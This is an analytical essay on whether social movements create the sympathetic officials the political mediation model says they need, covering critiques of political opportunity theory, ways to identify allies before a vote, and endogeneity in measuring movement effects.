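# Whether social movements can create the sympathetic officials they need

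## What does the political mediation model say about sympathetic officials?

A social movement is a sustained effort by people with little political power to change society by acting together. They may march, strike, petition, sue, lobby or vote. The political mediation model is one of the main explanations sociologists give for when such efforts change what governments do. According to the model, a movement's effect on policy depends on political conditions, above all on whether officials gain by helping it. A movement cannot pass laws itself, so it needs officials who will pass them.

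If movements win when they have allies in office, the next question is where those allies come from. Some arrive by luck, as when voters angry about the economy throw out one party and the newcomers happen to like the movement's cause. Others owe their seats, opinions or jobs to the movement. A group that thinks sympathetic officials arrive by luck should prepare and wait for them, while a group that thinks it can create them should spend money and time on doing so. This choice matters most for young causes with few allies in office, such as AI safety.

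Here, a sympathetic official, or ally, is any elected or appointed official inclined to help a movement's cause. The term covers both a senator who votes with the movement once and a civil servant who spends a career on its issue, though their value to the movement differs greatly.

### From mobilization to policy

In *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) briefly state the model while reviewing a decade of research. They count lobbying, lawsuits and press conferences as movement activity, along with marches and civil disobedience, but exclude lobbies for business and the professions, whose members already have a secure place in politics.

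Amenta and colleagues start from the premise that a movement does not control its political results. It can recruit members and build a common identity by its own efforts, but executives, legislators, administrators and judges make policy, and each answers to many other pressures. Earlier scholars had tended to assume that whatever helps a movement grow also helps it win. Amenta and colleagues compare the simplest version of this idea to friends chipping in for a pizza, who get it once they have the money.

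A large membership is not enough to win legislation, as the case of the Townsend Plan shows. In 1934 this American campaign for old-age pensions rapidly signed up nearly a million people, yet its witnesses gave Congress muddled testimony. Its call for pensions of $200 a month attracted elderly people, but opponents used that figure to turn the public against the more modest bill the campaign was actually sponsoring.

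The political mediation model adds steps between mobilization and policy. To have much influence, a movement must first bring together a fairly large number of committed people and make plausible claims. Officials must also see some benefit in helping the people the movement speaks for. The benefit might be a new electoral coalition, a firmer hold on an old one, better standing with the public, or more support for the mission of a government bureau. Officials may also act because the movement could disrupt one of these goals.

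None of this requires an official to believe in the cause. Amenta and colleagues say that movements typically need help from "like-minded" people in the state, but an official can see a benefit in helping without being like-minded, and vice versa. On this account, President Kennedy helped the women's movement for his own reasons when he set up a commission on the status of women in 1961. He had women voters to consider, and his party had a reason to avoid the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have antagonized its supporters in the labor unions.

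The last step is to fit tactics to circumstances. If the party in power favors the cause, and the agency in charge has professional staff who favor it too, limited or symbolic protest will probably be enough. A movement that lacks a supportive government or a capable agency has to be more assertive. Here that means being able to credibly give officials something they value, often their position, or take it from them, rather than being disruptive. Amenta and colleagues remark that politicians fear a movement that might remove them from office much more than one that might stage a sit-in.

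Amenta, Halfmann and Young (1999), in *The Strategies and Contexts of Social Protest*, tested this last claim on the Townsend movement in California, using historical comparison and regression analysis. The movement's effect on the state's old-age policy varied with political circumstances roughly as the model predicts. Amenta, Caren and Olasky (2005), in *Age for Leisure?*, then applied the model to old-age assistance across the states and to a 1939 Senate vote on pensions, with controls for public opinion. Both are serious tests, but they cover only one pension movement. Halfmann (2014) reports Amenta's view that the approach best suits long-running movements that have used various strategies in various settings. A movement only a few years old gives researchers much less to compare.

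Some evidence fits poorly with a simple reading of the model, which might suggest that each protest achieves more when officials are sympathetic. Oana found in a 2019 thesis that large rises in mobilization generally went with large shifts in public spending and policy agendas. Public support seemed to strengthen this effect, but elite support seemed to weaken it. Perhaps sympathetic officials make protest less necessary, since those who already mean to act will do so with or without another march. That would fit the claim that mild protest is enough when officials are sympathetic. It would also mean that allies and protest don't simply multiply each other's influence.

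### Five conditions for large national change

Small gains, such as getting an issue onto the agenda, seem to require few favorable conditions. Far-reaching change requires many at once. For a national movement with large aims in the United States, Amenta and colleagues list five:

1. a favorable partisan context;
2. an issue that is already on the political agenda;
3. strong organization and high mobilization;
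4. credible claims, addressed both to elites and to the general public;
5. plausible assertive action, such as electoral strategies that punish opponents of the policy and aid its friends.

They wrote this list for a country where a movement can rarely take control of the government through its own party. Amenta and Young (1999), in *Democratic States and Social Movements*, attribute this to winner-take-all elections, which discourage movements from forming parties and push them to influence existing parties and leaders instead. Some scholars would add a sixth condition, that public opinion favor the change.

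The third, fourth and fifth conditions describe the movement, and the first describes its surroundings. The second is somewhere in between, since protest is one of the things that put issues on agendas. The fifth condition can also affect the first. A movement that aids its friends and punishes its opponents at one election is trying to change the partisan context it will face afterward. If it succeeds, that later context is partly a result of the movement's earlier actions, even though it may look like a background condition.

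### The objection

I think the strongest form of the critique is that a movement can learn from the model how to act, given the allies it has, but much less about how it came to have them. This critique doesn't claim that the model is false.

A movement might spend ten years helping to fill a legislature with its supporters. A scholar who studies only the session in which the legislature passes the movement's bill would find mild protest, a friendly majority and a win, as the model predicts. The scholar would then credit the friendly majority and overlook the movement's ten years of work to help create it.

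Social scientists call a cause exogenous if it comes from outside the process under study, and endogenous if that process partly produces it. The distinction matters because research on movements relies heavily on the idea of political opportunity, meaning features of the political environment that help a movement arise or succeed, such as access to decision-makers, divided elites, elite allies or less repression. Meyer and Minkoff (2004) describe the basic premise of this research as the claim that exogenous factors raise or lower a movement's prospects. But an ally whom the movement produced is endogenous, and serves as a mediator, a step through which the movement's earlier work has its effect.

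The objection applies to some features of a state more than others. Amenta and Young point out that many aspects of a state are fixed at any given time and are the same for every movement. Federalism, the separation of powers and the rules for counting votes are examples, and no campaign will change them by next year. Officeholders can change sooner. Members of the US House face the voters every two years, so it is risky to treat a committee chair as given in the way one can reasonably treat a constitution.

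Banaszak, in *The Women's Movement Inside and Outside the State* (2010), presses the objection further. In December 1967 the *Washington Post* printed a photograph of Mary Eastwood picketing the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination. Eastwood was a government employee, as were many, perhaps most, of the other picketers, and they held upper-level posts. Scholars usually call sympathetic people inside the state "allies" and treat them as part of a movement's political opportunity. Banaszak argues that this is a mistake for women like Eastwood. An ally may help for reasons unrelated to the movement's, and only while helping serves the ally's interests. A movement member in a government job shares at least some of the movement's goals, passes on information more freely and coordinates more fully with those outside. Treating her as part of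 the environment therefore attributes the movement's own work to favorable circumstances.

The size of this error will vary from case to case. Banaszak draws on archives and on interviews with forty activists from a movement with many members in government. She notes that the civil rights movement of the 1960s had fewer members in government because African Americans had been largely excluded from government posts.

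Defenders of the model can fairly reply that Amenta and colleagues describe movements and states as shaping each other. They discuss movement members who take state positions, and report that the Townsend movement helped to elect legislators it had endorsed. They also concede that scholars have often claimed that electoral work has influence but rarely shown it. The model thus allows for movements making allies but does little to explain how they do it. Halfmann's proposal for extending the model has the same gap. He asks which settings best help movements adapt their strategies, and suggests that settings with many allies might do so by supplying information, but he treats those allies as already in place.

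This objection is milder than the charge that explaining success by opportunity is circular. Movements might still need allies to win even if they created every one of those allies. But whether they created them affects how much credit they deserve and what a movement without allies should do next.

### Four ways to gain an ally

Replacement means gaining an ally by changing who holds the office. A movement can endorse a candidate, send volunteers, raise money or work to defeat an incumbent. In the United States, party platforms do not bind candidates for Congress, so movements tend to focus on individual politicians and identify friends and enemies by their voting records and campaign promises.

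Conversion means changing what a sitting official believes or does. Either can change without the other. A briefing may persuade a legislator that a problem is real without changing her vote, while a skeptical colleague may switch his vote because people in his district care about the issue. Replacing one official can also convert others. If a movement defeats one incumbent, others may change their conduct to avoid losing their own seats, and a count of seats won would not include this effect.

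A movement can also place its own people inside government. Amenta and colleagues observe that representatives of American movement organizations are far more likely to enter government by appointment than by election. They caution that an appointee may belong to the group a movement speaks for without belonging to the movement. For example, a woman in a senior post may not be a feminist activist.

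An institutional activist is an official or staff member who pursues a movement's goals from inside. In *Institutional Activism*, Abers and Tatagiba describe how such people in Brazil's health bureaucracy do patient, craftsmanlike work within rigid structures, and how their ties to the movement outside bring obstacles as well as resources. Santoro and McGuire (1997), in *Social-Movement Insiders*, compared two kinds of US state policy: affirmative action and comparable worth, which means equal pay for jobs of equal value. They found that movement organizations were decisive for the adoption of affirmative action but not comparable worth, while institutional activists were decisive for comparable worth but not affirmative action. Bereni (2011), in *The Unobtrusive Action of Femocrats*, a review of Banaszak's book, adds that agencies matter as well as individuals, because an agency devoted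 to women's policy can shelter activists and keep their networks alive when street protest declines.

The remaining route is a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm or disclosure that draws the attention of the public and officials to a problem at the same time. It may give officials who had no view a reason to form one, or make a neglected issue decisive in an election. It therefore works by converting or replacing officials, but the movement may have had no part in causing the event, which makes credit especially hard to assign.

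### Votes, statements and champions

When a movement gains an ally in office, the ally's votes are the easiest benefit to count, but they come late in policymaking. Amenta and colleagues divide policymaking into setting the agenda, settling the content of a law, passing it and implementing it. A floor vote belongs to the passage stage, after the bill's content has been decided. Much of a legislature's business never reaches a recorded vote.

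A public statement can come earlier and may help put an issue on the agenda. But it is easy to make, and an official can adopt a movement's language without delivering anything. Conversely, in later work on old-age policy, Amenta (2022) and co-authors found that a movement's influence over benefits did not always bring influence over the ideas that officials endorsed.

A champion is an ally who spends effort on the cause, for example by writing bills, bargaining with colleagues or holding hearings. Advocacy groups treat creating champions as a distinct skill. Itad (2021), a consultancy that studied "champion building" for the Gates Foundation, uses the word for anyone with the power or influence to advance an issue, which would include people outside government. The narrower sense, limited to officials, fits this report's question better. Devlin-Foltz and Molinaro, in *Champions and "Champion-ness"*,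 offer advocates a tool for defining champions and tracking their activity over time, so that groups can check whether their efforts to create champions are working.

The distinction matters for the four routes because a method that secures a majority of promised votes might still leave a movement without a champion to write the bill. Fear of losing a seat can plausibly move a legislator to vote for a bill, but it is harder to see how fear alone would keep her drafting it for three years, or bring her back later to make sure an agency enforces the law.

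## Is it circular to explain a movement's success by its opportunities?

An explanation is circular when the only evidence for the cause is the effect itself. Suppose a historian writes that a pension bill passed because the political climate was favorable, and the only sign of a favorable climate is that the bill passed. If the bill had failed, the historian could have blamed an unfavorable climate. This kind of explanation fits either outcome, so it doesn't explain why the bill passed.

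Goodwin and Jasper (1999), in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, made this kind of criticism of political process theory, then the leading approach to social movements. The theory explains movements by political opportunities, together with organization and shared ideas about what is wrong. Goodwin and Jasper wrote mainly about why movements arise, but they also complained that scholars call almost anything an opportunity if, in hindsight, it helped a movement mobilize or reach its goals. That complaint therefore applies to explanations of success too.

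### Too broad or too narrow

Goodwin and Jasper see a problem with the claim that movements arise when political opportunities expand. If scholars define "opportunity" broadly, the claim becomes trivial and ultimately true by definition. If they define it narrowly, the claim can be tested, but it is false for many movements.

Explaining a movement by its opportunities becomes empty if "opportunity" is defined too broadly. Sidney Tarrow, a political scientist and a leading process theorist, defined movements as collective challenges by people who share purposes and keep up their conflict with elites or authorities. If an opportunity is a chance for people to act together, then every movement has had one, because a movement consists of people acting together. Scholars can avoid this strict tautology by counting as opportunities all the conditions that affect people's chances of acting together.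 But those conditions include wars, recessions, court rulings and cultural change, so whatever caused a given movement will count as an opportunity.

William Gamson and David Meyer, who worked within this tradition, had already warned in 1996 that political opportunity might become "a sponge that soaks up virtually every aspect of the social movement environment." They added that a concept used to explain so much might end up explaining nothing. Yet their own definition included institutions, culture, crises, alliances and policy shifts, and Doug McAdam, another leading process theorist, said they could be accused of adding to the problem.

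McAdam tried the narrow course. He proposed four dimensions of opportunity on which he thought most scholars agreed:

1. how open or closed the formal political system is;
2. how stable the alignments among elites are;
3. whether the movement has elite allies;
4. how able and how willing the state is to repress.

His list appeared in a volume whose other contributors did not keep to it. Oberschall, explaining the revolts of 1989 in Eastern Europe, added the legitimacy of the state, the international environment and short-term events such as failed reforms from above. Rucht added the state's capacity to carry out policy. Goodwin and Jasper's most extreme example comes from outside the volume, in Smith's study of the American movement for peace in Central America in the 1980s. Smith counted President Reagan's preoccupation with the region as an opportunity, although the movement had formed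 to oppose his policies there.

Another weakness of a short list is that the same factor can work in either direction. Hanspeter Kriesi observed that a powerful ally may bring a movement organization resources but also reduce its autonomy, which can threaten its long-term stability. A study by Brockett found that indiscriminate state violence in Central America at first drew more people into opposition. If scholars can say that one movement arose because repression eased and the next because it worsened, then any change in repression fits their explanation. So even a short list permits circular reasoning unless scholars specify in advance which way each factor should work.

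### What a movement can change

Goodwin and Jasper's larger complaint is "structural bias," by which they mean treating choices and shifting alliances as though they were as fixed as a constitution. To separate what is fixed from what is not, they sort parts of the political environment by how long they last and whether movements can affect them.

| | Movements usually cannot affect it, or only marginally | Movements affect it more often, or more powerfully |
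|---|---|---|
| Longer-term | Electoral systems and other political structures; constitutions; the state's physical capacity for repression | Laws; court decisions; administrative procedures |
| Shorter-term | Accidents and other external events; scandals and other disclosures; shifts in elite alliances | Actions of opponents and the state; media coverage of protest; actual repression |

In the left-hand column, Goodwin and Jasper list shifts in elite alliances, along with nuclear accidents, among the things that movements usually affect little or not at all. This makes their work hard to cite as evidence that movements make their own allies. They also criticize McAdam for treating shifting alliances as if they were fixed. The two positions are compatible, since an alliance can change quickly without the movement having changed it. But they weaken any argument that movements can shape elite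 alliances because those alliances are unstable.

The table is weak evidence on this question because Goodwin and Jasper offer it as a classification with loose boundaries and no data behind it. In the accompanying text, they write that strategic decisions affect nearly everything in it, meaning the decisions of protesters, opponents and state actors together. A shift in elite alliances is also a bigger change than gaining one friendly legislator. A movement that can't break up a governing coalition may still be able to help elect one of its members.

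The idea that movements can affect laws more easily than they can affect the alliances that pass them also seems odd. One possible explanation is that movements mostly get laws by working with whatever elite alignment they find. This is close to the political mediation model.

### The replies

In *Paradigm Warriors*, Tarrow (1999) replied with annoyance to Goodwin and Jasper in the same issue of the journal. He opened with two deliberately crude accounts of the 1994 rebellion in Chiapas, in southern Mexico. In one, insurgents rebelled when a divided ruling party no longer dared to repress them and opposition parties offered support. In the other, indigenous people rose to defend a threatened identity. Tarrow called both accounts cartoons and accused Goodwin and Jasper of attacking a cartoon of political process theory.

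His substantive point is that opportunity was never meant to explain collective action by itself. His own book had explained it by a combination of opportunities, familiar forms of protest, social networks and shared understandings. Goodwin and Jasper, he argues, focused on opportunities and neglected the interaction among challengers, opponents and third parties, which he regards as central to the tradition. They had also quoted his statement that people join movements in response to opportunities and then create new ones, so he can hardly be accused of thinking that opportunities always come from outside the movement.

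This reply answers part of the dilemma. If opportunity is one cause among several, it can be defined narrowly without having to explain every feature of every movement. But the reply doesn't help anyone who says opportunity is necessary, because a single movement that arose without one would refute that claim. Tarrow also accepts that circularity is a real danger. He says his own opportunity cartoon answers the question "why now?" but specifies opportunity so broadly that one can read any political change as an opportunity after the event.

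Ruud Koopmans, a sociologist who also replied in 1999, called for splitting up the concept of opportunity. Six years later, his *The Missing Link Between Structure and Agency* acknowledged that the evidence seemed to support the critics. Some studies found that opportunity had no effect, and others found that the same variable had opposite effects in different places. Koopmans thought that more precise measures would solve part of the problem. He wanted scholars to say whether they were explaining protest, organizational strength or policy success, and to measure the opportunities relevant to a particular movement and policy area. He complained of papers on American movements that measured opportunity only by such things as the number of Democrats in Congress.

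In *Specifying the Concept of Political Opportunity Structures*, Berclaz and Giugni (2005) show that more precise measures of opportunity can explain behavior that general measures fail to predict. On the usual general measures, Switzerland is open to challengers and France is closed, so migrants should be more active and more moderate in Switzerland. Between 1990 and 1998, they were less active and less moderate there. Migrants took part in 12.7% of all public claims about immigration and ethnic relations in France, against 6.0% in Switzerland. Violent forms made up 12.3% of migrants' claims in Switzerland and 5.3% in France. Berclaz and Giugni attribute the difference largely to citizenship rules. Switzerland tied nationality to ethnic descent, which left migrants less able to use its open institutions, while France made citizenship easier to obtain.

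The general theory made a prediction here that turned out to be wrong, so it is not a tautology. The repair is also sound, because one can look up a country's citizenship rules without knowing how much its migrants protest. But repairs of this kind can bring the original problem back. Meyer (2004), in *Protest and Political Opportunities*, a review of three decades of research, observes that scholars rarely disprove or replace an opportunity variable, and often simply add another. If they add one after every failed prediction, the concept of opportunity can again expand to fit any outcome.

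Koopmans believed that better measurement would not solve a deeper problem, which was that nobody had explained how opportunities shape what activists do. He proposed a mechanism borrowed from Darwin. Groups and tactics vary, there are far more of them than the public, the press or the legislature can attend to, and most fail. Those that happen to suit their surroundings survive and are imitated. Activists' behavior can therefore come to fit the political situation even if they misread it. This is a plausible account of how context matters, but like the rest of the theory, it is circular unless scholars can identify suitable surroundings without checking which groups survived in them.

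Edwin Amenta and Drew Halfmann, who both helped develop the political mediation model, took up the problem in "Opportunity Knocks," a chapter in a 2012 collection edited by Goodwin and Jasper. Its subtitle includes the phrase "the trouble with political opportunity." The title of Jasper's introduction, *From Political Opportunity Structures to Strategic Interaction*, shows where the editors hoped the field would go. Amenta and Halfmann's work on the Townsend Plan contains a practical answer to the charge of circularity. They ask what makes a movement influential separately from what makes it grow, and they describe the political context by facts that can be observed independently of the outcome, such as which party holds power.

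### Fifty tests

The same collection ends with the most direct test of the opportunity thesis. For *Are Protestors Opportunists?*, Goodwin had a team of analysts examine fifty episodes of protest, rebellion and cultural change, from peasant revolts in the French Revolution to the rise of the Taliban. They worked mainly from one or two published studies of each case and coded four factors adapted from McAdam's list. A factor scored 1 if a causal mechanism it implied was clearly important, and 0 if no such mechanism seemed important.

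| Factor | Democratic settings (22 cases) | Other or mixed settings (28 cases) | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing access to the political system | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Divisions among elites | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| Elite allies | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| Declining repression | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| None of the four | 13 | 6 | 19 |

Nineteen of the fifty cases have no opportunity factor. They include the early movement against the Vietnam War, the Iranian Revolution, the Chinese student movement of 1989 and the AIDS activists of ACT UP. Hip-hop and Alcoholics Anonymous, which arguably sought nothing from the state, are also among the nineteen, but leaving out the four purely cultural cases still gives fifteen of forty-six. The thesis does worst in democracies, where most of the scholars who developed it were working. Elite allies mattered in fewer than a third of the democratic cases.

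Amenta himself coded the Townsend movement and gave it four zeros, which appear beside a note that the movement's contemporaries viewed the executive as sympathetic. A zero therefore means that the analyst judged that sympathetic officials were not an important reason for a movement's rise, even if the movement had some.

This coding is based on a 1991 article by Amenta and Zylan, which Meyer's review also lists as evidence *for* political opportunity. Amenta and Zylan found that Townsend clubs gained more members in states with favorable party systems and allies. Both readings can be right, because allies may explain where the clubs grew without explaining why a national campaign for pensions began.

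Other entries in the fifty-case table suggest how much the results depended on the analyst. McAdam had written that expanding opportunities could not easily explain the American gay rights movement of 1969, since it emerged after Richard Nixon became president, and Goodwin and Jasper used this remark in 1999. Yet the table lists gay liberation as one of only three movements with all four factors present. Tarrow's cartoon of Chiapas showed a government reluctant to use repression, but the analyst for that case noted intense repression and found that only divisions among elites were important.

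Meyer reports similar weaknesses in an earlier version of the exercise, which covered a hundred books. Goodwin's coders found at least one factor in fifty-nine of them, but he acknowledged that they interpreted the factors very differently and agreed very little. Some of the books also predated the theory, so their writers had not looked for opportunities, and coders relying on them might miss some.

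Even with these flaws, the test shows that the thesis isn't circular in its narrow form. A tautology is true in every case, but the thesis that movements need one of these four opportunities fails in nineteen of the fifty cases. As a universal claim it appears to be false, which is what Goodwin and Jasper had predicted for anyone who chose a narrow definition.

All fifty cases are movements that arose, so they can show that an opportunity was not necessary, but not whether opportunities make movements more likely. That would require looking at times and places where no movement appeared. The analysts also didn't code whether the movements won, so the cases show almost nothing about whether allies help to pass laws.

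This matters because the conditions that help a movement grow can differ from those that help it win. Meyer's review includes two studies of activism by homeless people in US cities. In one, sympathetic allies helped the activists influence policy. In the other, hardship and resources explained how much protest there was, but political opportunity did not. Meyer found a sharper contrast in his own work on the American movement against nuclear weapons. Activists reached the widest audience when policy was hostile and the usual routes to influence were shut, which was also when they had the least hope of getting what they wanted. Visible protest was least likely when the president publicly embraced their aims. It would therefore have been wrong to predict more protest from the presence of allies in this case, though the same allies might have helped greatly with policy.

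### Does the charge reach political mediation?

The fifty cases therefore don't count for or against the political mediation model, which is about how movements affect policy. But the model becomes circular in a similar way if researchers treat officials' help as evidence that they saw a benefit in helping. Officials who help on purpose presumably see some point in it, and a patient historian can always find one to attribute to them, such as votes, reputation, a grateful agency or a clear conscience. If any of these counts as a benefit, then "officials help when they see a benefit" is as hard to refute as "movements arise when people have a chance to act together."

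Koopmans describes the same problem in theories of rational choice. If only successful actors count as rational, the theory is a tautology because it uses success to identify rationality. If everyone counts as rational given what they knew, the theory is trivial because it fits any outcome. The same warning applies to political mediation if "rational" is replaced with "saw a benefit."

The model is not circular, because it makes comparative claims that evidence could contradict. It implies that the same mobilization, or the same mild tactics, will achieve more in some political settings than in others. Researchers could find no such difference, or find the reverse. The California research on the Townsend movement did find a difference between settings. Oana, however, found that elite support seemed to weaken the effect of mobilization, which is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the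 model.

All of this depends on measuring the setting separately from the result. That is harder for mediation than for some other theories, because the most obvious sign that an official is an ally, a vote for the movement's bill, is also part of the outcome.

### Identifying allies before the vote

Suppose a legislature passes a movement's bill by 55 votes to 45. If a researcher defines an ally as anyone who voted for the bill, the movement had 55 allies, and the researcher can conclude that it won because it had a majority of allies. But under this definition, movements have a majority of allies whenever their bills pass and lack one whenever they fail. The correlation between allies and success is perfect, but it can't explain why a bill passed because allies are identified by their votes.

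Now suppose an ally is anyone who voted for a similar measure two years earlier, and that there were 40 of them. Of these, 36 vote for the new bill and 4 do not, and 19 other members supply the rest of the majority. The researcher learns that past allies were fairly reliable but too few to pass the bill alone, and still has to explain why the other 19 voted for it. They can also look for another state where the movement began with 40 allies and lost. If such states are common, having 40 allies explains less than it seemed to.

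A usable rule follows. *Decide who counts as an ally from evidence dated before the campaign began, apply the same standard wherever the bill might have passed, and leave the list alone once the result is known.*

Researchers should start from the campaign rather than the final vote, because sponsors rewrite bills to attract particular members. A legislator who announces her support the week before a vote may be responding to an amendment written for her. Her announcement precedes the vote, but it is part of the process the researcher is trying to explain.

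The standard has to cover failures because scholars would otherwise miss opportunities that nobody used. Meyer warns that scholars who start from successful mobilization or policy change and then look back for the opening risk a tautology, because they define opportunity "backwards." He wants a concept that would let them recognize missed opportunities, when activists could have succeeded but did not try. For allies, that means counting friendly legislators in states where no one introduced a bill. Ideally, coders would do this without knowing what happened in each state, whereas Goodwin's analysts read books about famous movements and could hardly avoid knowing the outcomes.

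Earlier votes on the same issue are usually the best evidence, although a new issue may have produced none. Party membership is always available and nobody can adjust it afterward, but it is the crude sort of measure Koopmans complained about. On a question that does not divide the parties, it sorts legislators almost at random. Written pledges and bills sponsored in earlier sessions fall somewhere between votes and party membership. Sponsorship also helps identify likely champions.

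The benefit an official stands to gain must also be measured using facts that exist before she acts. A researcher might use the margin of a legislator's last victory and the number of movement members in her district. The model then predicts which legislators should help, and some of them may not.

Under this rule, a legislator whom the movement wins over during the campaign does not count as an ally at the start. Her conversion is part of what the researcher is trying to explain, and adding her to the original list would overstate the movement's initial advantages and hide one of its achievements. Even a correctly dated list, however, does not show which of the original 40 allies owed their seats to the movement's earlier campaigns.

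## What goes wrong if movements make the allies that are said to help them?

Suppose 25 of the 40 original allies in the last example owe their seats to the movement's decade of recruiting candidates. A researcher who lists all 40 as starting advantages has followed the dating rule, but she is treating those 25 as luck when they resulted from the movement's own work.

This problem is called endogeneity, and measuring allies better does not solve it. An endogenous cause can be real, well documented and powerful, unlike the cause in a circular explanation, but the researcher is mistaken about who deserves credit for it. Moving the cutoff date back helps less than one might hope, since a thirty-year-old movement has spent most of that time affecting who holds office.

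Researchers can also make the opposite mistake. If the officials were allies before the movement began and would have acted anyway, researchers who assume that the movement made them allies will credit it with the officials' work.

### Three explanations for one table

Strong movements and sympathetic officials tend to turn up in the same places. This could happen in at least three ways:

- The movement makes the ally, for example by sending volunteers to a friendly candidate who then wins.
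- The ally encourages the movement. People join because success looks likely, or because officials offer access and money, and some officials have even helped to found movement organizations.
- Public opinion produces both. Where most people care about an issue, more of them become activists and more of them elect friendly legislators, even if the activists and legislators have no effect on each other.

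Which of these is true matters a lot, as an invented example shows. Of 200 states, 100 have strong movements and 100 have weak ones.

| | States | States that pass the policy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong movement, ally in power | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Strong movement, no ally | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Weak movement, ally in power | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Weak movement, no ally | 80 | 8 | 10% |

The policy passes in 34% of the states with strong movements and 18% of those with weak ones, a gap of 16 percentage points. But it passes in 50% of states with an ally and 10% of states without one, regardless of the movement's strength. A researcher who controls for allies will therefore report that movements make no difference and that only sympathetic officials matter.

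If the movements made the allies, that report is badly wrong. A strong movement raises the chance of having an ally by 40 points, from 20% to 60%, and an ally raises the chance of passing the policy by 40 points, from 10% to 50%. Multiplying the two (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16) gives the whole 16-point gap in the chance of passage. The movements affected policy only by getting their allies into power, but many states passed the policy because they did.

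Now suppose the allies came first. Of the 80 states with an ally, 60 (75%) have a strong movement, compared with 40 (33%) of the 120 states without an ally. On this reading, allies attract movements and also pass the policy, and the movements themselves may have no effect on whether it passes.

Public opinion can produce the same table. Suppose the public favors the policy in 100 states and opposes it in the other 100. Of the favorable states, 75 have strong movements and 25 have weak ones, and 80% of each group have an ally (60 of the 75 and 20 of the 25). None of the unfavorable states has an ally, although 25 of them have strong movements. Together, these groups give exactly the four rows above. But the movements again have no effect, since the policy passes in 42% of the favorable states and 10% of the unfavorable ones whether the movement is strong or weak.

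A researcher cannot determine which of these explanations is right from the four rows alone, whatever statistical technique they use. They need other information, such as when the allies took office or what voters thought beforehand. More than one explanation may also be partly right. If the movements caused half of the 40-point difference in allies and public opinion caused the rest, the movements' effect would be 8 points.

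### Controlling for a consequence

Researchers "control" for a variable when they compare only cases in which it is the same. This is the usual way to avoid being misled by a common cause such as public opinion. But it distorts the results when the cause they are studying affects the variable.

Avidit Acharya, Matthew Blackwell and Maya Sen discuss a common version of this mistake in *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias* (2016). A researcher finds an effect, controls for a later step, sees the effect vanish, and concludes that the later step explains it. In the invented example, controlling for allies makes the 16 points vanish. With that control, the analysis estimates how much a strong movement adds if a state's allies stay the same. That is a reasonable thing to ask, but a movement's funders would want to know how much they would lose if the movement had never existed.

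Controlling for allies can also give a wrong answer to the narrower question. Another 200 invented states each have an ally if they have a strong movement, a favorable public or both. Half have strong movements, half have favorable publics, and the two are unrelated. The policy passes in 10% of states with neither a favorable public nor an ally. An ally raises that rate by 40 percentage points, and a favorable public raises it by 20.

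In these states, a strong movement raises the policy's chance of passing from 40% to 60%. But among only the states with allies, the policy passes 60% of the time with a strong movement and 70% with a weak one, so strong movements seem to do harm. This happens because a state with a weak movement has an ally only if its public is favorable, and a favorable public also helps the policy pass. By looking only at states with allies, the researcher creates a link between weak movements and favorable publics that does not exist across all the states.

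In this example, she could fix the problem by also controlling for public opinion. In practice, many things help both elect an ally and pass a law, and she may not have measured them all. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen recommend estimating the later step's effect separately, subtracting it from the outcome, and then measuring what remains of the original cause's effect. Their method still requires data on whatever influences both the later step and the outcome.

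Randomized experiments are open to the same error. Jacob Montgomery, Brendan Nyhan and Michelle Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, show that researchers can spoil a randomized comparison by controlling for something that happened after the treatment, or by dropping cases because of it. If a movement chose districts for canvassing at random, and a researcher then studied only the districts where its candidate won, the canvassed and uncanvassed districts would no longer be comparable.

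### What an interaction shows

Much of the evidence for the political mediation model consists of interactions, in which the size of one factor's effect depends on another factor. The invented table of strong and weak movements contains no interaction, because a strong movement adds nothing to the chance of passage with or without an ally. So a movement could exert all its influence through the allies it made and still show no interaction with them.

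Suppose instead that, among states with an ally, the policy passes 70% of the time where the movement is strong and 40% where it is weak, and that in states without an ally it passes 10% of the time in both cases. Movement and ally now interact, much as the model predicts. If the states are otherwise alike, this is good evidence that the movement does something, but it doesn't show where the allies came from. With the same numbers of allies as before, the policy passes in 46% of the strong-movement states and 16% of the weak ones. If the movements made the extra allies, their effect is the full 30-point difference. If the allies arose independently, the movements add 30 points in the 40% of states that have an ally and nothing elsewhere, which averages 12 points.

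The word "mediation" in "political mediation model" can mislead readers, because the model is largely about factors that change the size of an effect. Statisticians call these moderators, not mediators.

This affects how to read a striking figure from Amenta and colleagues. They examined 45 articles, published between 2001 and 2009, that covered 54 movements or movement organizations. In 50 of the 54 cases, researchers found at least one positive link between the movement and a political outcome, and in 47 of those 50 the influence was "mediated." This means that the size of the movement's effect varied with some other factor. It does not mean that 47 movements worked through allies, still less that they created them. (The accompanying table seems to count the 47 out of all 54 cases, which would lower the share from 94% to 87%.)

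The other factor was also not always political. The partisan setting was the most common, but it accounts for only 18 movements. Eleven cases involved different sorts of tactics, and six involved the stage a bill had reached. The count supports the broad claim that circumstances matter, which few people would dispute, more strongly than the claim that sympathetic officials are the circumstance that matters.

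Only one of the 54 cases dealt with a movement's effect on who won elections. In that case, the "us against them" language that attracted members to the Ku Klux Klan hurt it at the polls. Scholars in this period had studied how movements fare under different governments far more often than how movements change governments.

*Useless Protest* (Giugni 2007) tested the two ideas against each other, using American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements from 1975 to 1995. In its indirect-effect model, protest first wins over political allies or the public, who then change policy. In its joint-effect model, protest works only when allies or favorable opinion are present at the same time. Giugni measured allies by the Democratic share of seats in Congress and by politicians' supportive statements in the *New York Times*, and measured policy mainly by government spending.

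Giugni found no complete chain from protest to allies to policy. Peace protests were followed by more supportive statements from politicians, but these had no detectable effect on defense spending. Environmental spending grew faster when there were more Democrats in Congress, but ecology protests did not lead politicians to make more supportive statements. The joint-effect model had somewhat more support, since environmental spending rose more after years with both many ecology protests and many supportive statements.

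This is weak evidence that movements don't make allies. Giugni tested whether protest changed politicians' statements but not whether it changed the number of Democratic seats, so his indirect-effect model leaves out elections. His one-year lag would also miss the effect of a movement that took a decade to fill a legislature with allies. When he replaced protest with the membership of movement organizations, larger memberships were associated with more supportive statements for all three movements, which fits the idea that movements influence what officials are willing to say.

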